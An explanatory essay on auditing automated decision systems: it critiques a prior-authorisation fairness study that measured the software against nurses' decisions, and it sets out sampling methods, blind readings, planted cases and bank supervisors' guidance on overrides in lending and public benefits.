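*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) measured a program's errors by comparing its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, to see whether it made more errors for some groups than for others. Prior authorisation is the process by which American health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment before a patient has it. The program, made by Anterior, where all three researchers work, reads the patient's records and the insurer's guidelines, then recommends either approval or further review, but never denial.

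| Comparison | Cases | Software's "error rate" in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6,505 | Women 5.8%, men 6.3% |
| Age | 6,786 | 22–50 5.8%, over 50 6.3% |
| Type of insurance (a stand-in for income) | 1,929 | Lower 5.9%, higher 5.7% |
| Race | 920 | Non-white 6.7%, white 7.3% |

The company decided in advance to accept a gap of up to five percentage points between groups. It concluded that there were no meaningful differences by sex, age or income, and called the result for race inconclusive because the records gave a patient's race in only 920 cases. Five points is a generous allowance when the error rate is about 6%, because one group could have nearly twice the error rate of another and still pass. The total error rate also combines wrong approvals, which cost the insurer money, with unnecessary reviews, which make patients wait.

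The larger problem is what the comparison leaves out. When the software and a nurse disagree, one of them is right. When they agree, they may both be wrong, and the study counts that as a success. The software's true error rate is:

true error rate = mistakes that the nurses share + disagreements in which the nurses are right

Suppose the software and the nurses disagree in 6% of cases for both men and women, and the nurses are right whenever they disagree. Suppose also that both make the same mistake in 2% of men's cases and 8% of women's. The software's true error rates are then 8% for men and 14% for women, but a study of this kind would report 6% for each and no gap. Shared mistakes are plausible here because the nurses worked from the same records and guidelines as the software. Michigan's fraud investigators repeated thousands of the computer's errors because both applied the same bad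 rule.

It also matters whether the nurses could see the software's recommendations, which the paper's main text does not specify. If they could, every wrong recommendation that a nurse accepted would count as correct. The less carefully the nurses checked, the better the software would look, and a nurse who accepted everything would give it a perfect score. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be wrong or biased, but their tolerance limits and statistical tests cannot correct for this.

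Canada's immigration department avoided part of this problem by testing its work permit tool on cases that officers had decided before the tool existed.

If the developer retrains the model on its reviewers' decisions, the model learns to imitate people who have partly been imitating it. Agreement can then rise with each round of retraining while the true error rate stays the same.

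## How are the three lanes audited?

An auditor can check a three-lane system by drawing random cases from each lane and having experienced staff decide them again without seeing the score or the first decision. In the review lane, the auditor also has to test the reviewers, who make 282 of the invented lender's 457 mistakes. Many organisations rely on figures they already collect, such as appeals and overrides, but these cover only some of the mistakes.

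### Sampling the automatic lanes

The auditor samples the two automatic lanes separately, because the approval lane can contain only false approvals and the refusal lane only false refusals. Reviewers receive the sampled files in their ordinary queue, without being told which files are samples. If a reviewer disagrees with the software, a senior colleague investigates and settles the case. Approved applicants do not have to wait for the audit, and the organisation can reverse any wrong refusals it finds.

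A careful reviewer can usually tell whether a benefits or visa applicant qualified. In lending, blind review mainly detects decisions that broke the lender's guidelines or relied on bad information, because reviewers can't tell whether someone will repay. To find its other mistakes, the lender has to wait for repayment records and approve a few people at random from the auto-decline lane.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to show that fewer than 1% of its automatic approvals are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, each randomly chosen case would have a 99% chance of being right. The chance of drawing 300 right ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An agency that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The general formula is:

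n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases to check, C is the confidence level and p is the error rate that the auditor wants to rule out. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for bank examiners, gives this formula and a table of results. At 95% confidence, an examiner must find no errors in 299 cases to rule out an error rate above 1%, in 99 cases for 3% and in 59 cases for 5%. The formula assumes that the lane is large, and the number of cases to check doesn't depend on exactly how large.

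The more errors the sample contains, the higher the error rate among all cases could be. With one error in 300 cases, the agency can rule out only rates above 1.6%, and with six, only rates above 3.9%. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners find two errors in 29 loans. That is 7% of the sample, but the rate among all the loans could be as high as 20%.

The OCC requires examiners to choose the limit and the confidence level before they draw the sample, so that they can't pick a limit that the results happen to meet. They must also choose the cases at random. In an example from the OCC's 2026 lending handbook, examiners deliberately include all the riskiest loans in a sample of 24 and find that the bank accounted for five wrongly. They can report the five mistakes, but because the sample wasn't random, they can't conclude that the bank gets 21% of such loans wrong.

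Audit reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 2% of automatic approvals are wrong and reviewers misjudge 4% of cases, whether the approval was right or wrong. In a sample of 300, they would flag about six real errors and 12 correct approvals, so the senior colleague's check is important. Errors that reviewers overlook are harder to deal with. If they notice only 80% of wrong approvals, finding no errors in a sample of 300 rules out error rates above about 1.2%, rather than 1%.

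### Small groups need a larger share of the sample

The invented lender automatically refuses 520 people, of whom 20 are in group B. A 5% sample of this lane would contain 26 people, of whom an average of one would be from group B. The sample would have a 35% chance of containing nobody from group B.

The lender should therefore check all 20. The OCC similarly advises examiners who want a conclusion about one segment of a bank's loans to treat that segment as a separate population. If a population is smaller than the required sample, the OCC says they can review all of it.

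Even 20 cases may be too few. If two of the 20 refusals were wrong, the error rate for that month would be 10%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. The lender can combine several months, though at 20 cases a month it would take 15 months to reach 300. If it changed its model or cut-offs during that time, the earlier cases would be weak evidence about the current system.

When an auditor checks a larger share of one group's cases than another's, they must weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the auditor checks 50 of group A's 500 refusals and finds five errors, then checks all 20 of group B's refusals and finds six. The raw error rate is 11 out of 70, or 16%. But each person checked in group A represents ten people, so the estimate for the whole refusal lane is 56 errors in 520 refusals, or 11%.

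### Testing the reviewers

Managers sometimes check only the decisions that go against the software, as the Home Office's visa managers did. This misses most of the mistakes that even a good reviewer makes. Ana, the better of the two invented reviewers described earlier, left 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Ten were wrong overrides, and the other 30 were wrong recommendations that she accepted. If a reviewer accepted every recommendation, managers using this method would have no decisions to check.

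An auditor should therefore sample agreements as well as overrides, and enough of them. In 60 agreements, Ana would have about two mistakes and her weaker colleague Tom about six, but chance could easily explain that difference. In 300, she would have about ten and he would have 29, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

#### Second blind readings

In this test, a second reviewer decides the case without seeing the score, the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer should see any evidence the first one gathered, such as notes from a call to an employer. Otherwise the two may disagree only because they had different information.

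A disagreement proves that one of the reviewers is wrong, but an agreement doesn't prove that both are right. For yes-or-no decisions:

average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + share of cases that both get wrong

Half the rate at which two reviewers disagree is only a minimum for their average error rate, because both can be wrong about the same case. If each makes mistakes in 20% of cases, independently of the other, they disagree in 32% of cases and are both wrong in 4%. Half the disagreement rate is 16%, and adding the 4% gives the correct error rate of 20%. If they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, although each is still wrong in 20% of cases.

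Reviewers who had the same training or follow the same bad rule are likely to make the same mistakes, and these shared mistakes can hide a gap between groups.

#### Planted cases

An auditor can also put files with known answers into the queue and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. This is the most direct test of whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. With 30 wrong recommendations, the auditor would expect Ana to correct about 21 and Tom about three.

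Some planted files should carry correct recommendations, to catch reviewers who reverse too many. Each planted file should also contain enough evidence to show whether its recommendation is right, such as a loan application that names an employer that has closed down. The file of a past borrower who defaulted after losing a job is a poor choice, because approving that loan may have been reasonable at the time.

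Planted cases can also test for unequal treatment. The auditor gives two versions of the same file to different reviewers. The versions differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as a name. If one group's versions are approved more often across many pairs, the detail probably affected the decisions.

The main weakness of planted files is that reviewers may recognise them and take more care with them. Files with clear answers may also be easier than real ones, so a reviewer can do well on them and still be poor at judging the ambiguous cases that make up much of the review lane.

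#### Random assignment

If the lender assigns cases to reviewers at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix, so differences in their approval rates reflect how strict they are. Suppose two reviewers get 400 cases each and approve 70% and 60%. If they were equally strict, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. With 50 cases each, it would happen more than a quarter of the time.

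The lender can make the same comparison within each group. If one reviewer's approval rate is 15 percentage points lower for group B than for group A, and the gap is five points for colleagues with similar caseloads, the lender should look into that reviewer's decisions. But if all the reviewers are equally unfair to group B, none of them will stand out. The lender also can't use random assignment to distinguish Ana from Tom if they approve the same number of people, so it needs blind readings or planted cases as well.

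#### Time and reasons

Records of how long each review took can reveal reviews that were too short to be real. If a file takes at least three minutes to read and a reviewer decides most files in 40 seconds, the reviewer can't be reading them. A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, because it may have stayed open while the reviewer was at lunch. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each recommended refusal and one minute on each recommended approval is probably checking only the refusals.

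Recording the reasons for overrides helps lenders see which ones are worth making. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) divided overrides into those that follow a bank policy, those based on information the model lacks, and those based on a "gut feeling". If the loans that reviewers approve on a gut feeling default much more often than the others, the lender can restrict that type of override.

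Written reasons are weaker evidence of how a reviewer decided. Reviewers can write them afterwards or paste in standard wording, as some Home Office visa officers did. If reviewers must write a reason to override but need only click to agree, they also have an incentive to agree. A lender could avoid this by requiring a short reason for both.

### Why appeals are a biased measure of error

As with YouTube's removals, appeals reveal almost nothing about false approvals, and people with a strong case are more likely to appeal than others.

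In the invented lender's auto-decline lane, 52 of the 520 refusals are wrong. Suppose half of those 52 people appeal, along with 10% of the other 468, and the lender decides every appeal correctly. It would receive about 73 appeals and uphold 26, a success rate of 36%, which is more than three times the true error rate of 10%. Dividing the 26 by all 520 refusals would give 5%, half the true rate.

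Appeals can also hide a gap between groups. If wrongly refused people in group B are half as likely to appeal as those in group A, perhaps because fewer of them know they can, the system will appear to make fewer mistakes about group B.

Michigan's unemployment agency is an extreme example. It re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. A measure of error based on appeals would have missed all of those mistakes.

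Appeals can still reveal what kinds of mistakes a system makes. A few successful appeals with the same cause can expose a faulty rule, and the auditor can then search for everyone else it affected.

### What to report each month

A lender should publish or at least record the following figures for each group:

| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Review share | Cases sent to review ÷ all applications |
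| Waiting time | The median, and the time by which 90% of people had a decision, in each lane |
| False approvals | Estimated wrong approvals ÷ all approvals, separately for the auto-approve and review lanes |
| False declines | Estimated wrong refusals ÷ all refusals, separately for the auto-decline and review lanes |
| Overrides of recommended approvals | Applicants refused against the recommendation ÷ recommended approvals |
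| Overrides of recommended refusals | Applicants approved against the recommendation ÷ recommended refusals |

The lender should give the number of cases behind each percentage. With 20 automatic refusals a month in group B, one extra mistake raises the error rate by five percentage points, so a 12-month average is more informative than the monthly rate. The lender should also record which model and cut-offs it used each month, to help explain any changes.

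The audit needs the 90% figure for waiting times because a median can hide long waits. If most reviews take two days but a tenth take six weeks, the median will still be two days. The audit also has to count cases still waiting at the end of the month, or a growing backlog could make the average wait look shorter.

### How this compares with supervisors' guidance

US bank supervisors once gave more specific advice about overrides than they do now. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC told banks to set a maximum override rate, track overrides by reason and measure how the resulting loans performed. It told large lenders to produce reports on their scoring models at least quarterly. Examiners could compare people approved through overrides with people from protected groups who had similar scores but were refused.

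The OCC also objected to some banks leaving their review lanes out of their override figures. If a bank sent applicants with scores of 190 to 210 to an analyst, for example, the OCC wanted it to count overrides from the upper cut-off of 210, so that approving someone with a score of 200 would be an override.

This would include the review lane in the figures, but the result is hard to interpret. At the invented lender, 3,850 people fall short of automatic approval. If reviewers approved exactly the 2,721 people in the review lane who would repay, the override rate would be 71%, even though the reviewers made no mistakes. Comparing each decision with the model's recommendation is more informative.

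The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026) and issued new guidance on models with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC the same day. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026) recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model over time and having independent experts challenge it, but does not mention overrides.

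The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the agencies planned to ask banks how they use these. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, so it may not cover a rule that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy.

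The OCC's handbooks still cover overrides. *Retail Lending* (2021) defines override rates and tells examiners to check that banks have controls on manual reviews, including monitoring reports and periodic checks by independent staff. The OCC's 2026 lending handbook repeats the advice on manual reviews and lists the number, type and performance of overrides among the factors examiners should consider when deciding how closely to examine a bank's lending.

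The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. Under its *Input and Output Overrides*, banks must limit overrides, document them and have internal auditors review how they manage them. If staff often make large changes to a model's results, the bank must recalibrate or replace the model. That makes sense if the staff are usually right, but a bank full of reviewers like Tom would have to recalibrate or replace a model that was better than they were. A strict limit could also discourage reviewers like Ana from correcting mistakes.

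Public-sector audits can examine delay more thoroughly than error. The Auditor General of Canada's immigration audit compared waiting times by route and nationality, a comparison with no equivalent in bank guidance on models. The audit was about speed, so it did not establish whether either route made the right decisions.

Audits that cover both the software and the people using it are still rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds of them proposed or described an audit method without applying an existing one. The review also cites an earlier finding that 57% of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the full system. Its search ended in November 2024, so it would not include more recent audits.

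### Does an audit take too much reviewer time?

A lender with a long queue may object that every hour spent on an audit is an hour taken from real applicants. The objection has some force. Suppose the invented lender, which can handle 3,330 reviews a month, adopts this plan:

| Monthly checks | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 50 of 5,250 | 50 of 900 | 100 |
| Automatic refusals | 30 of 500 | 20 of 20 | 50 |
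| Second readings of reviewed cases | 60 of 2,250 | 60 of 1,080 | 120 |
| Planted files | – | – | 60 |
| Total | | | 330 |

The audit would take about a tenth of the reviewers' time. If the lender freed that time by automatically approving 330 people from the 10% band, it would make about 20 more mistakes a month.

One weak reviewer can do more damage than this audit. Tom left 120 more mistakes than Ana in 1,000 cases, as many as the audit would cause in six months. If the lender has six reviewers, each would see about 30 planted files with wrong recommendations in that time, enough to tell Tom from Ana. The audit would also check 300 automatic approvals in each group. If it found no problems, the lender would have gained only reassurance in return for the mistakes the audit caused, but it couldn't have known that in advance.

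The lender can also limit the reviewer time that audits take. Random assignment and time records take almost none, and internal auditors or compliance staff can do some of the blind readings. A second reading done before the applicant gets a decision can prevent a mistake.

Auditors can also start with a small sample and check more cases only if they find errors. *Sequential Sampling for Homogenous Assets for Low-Risk Institutions*, a procedure for examiners of US savings institutions, starts with 15 loans, and the examiner stops if they are all sound. If not, the examiner expands the sample to 25, 34 and then 43 loans, allowing up to one, two and three errors respectively.

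This procedure saves time, but it gives weaker assurance than its stated 90% confidence level suggests, because a bad set of loans gets several chances to pass. If 15% of the loans had errors, the chance of passing would be below 10% with any one of these sample sizes alone, but about 19% over the whole procedure. The samples are also far too small to detect an error rate of 1% or 2%. A lender could use a procedure like this for quick monthly checks while building up a sample of 300 over a longer period.
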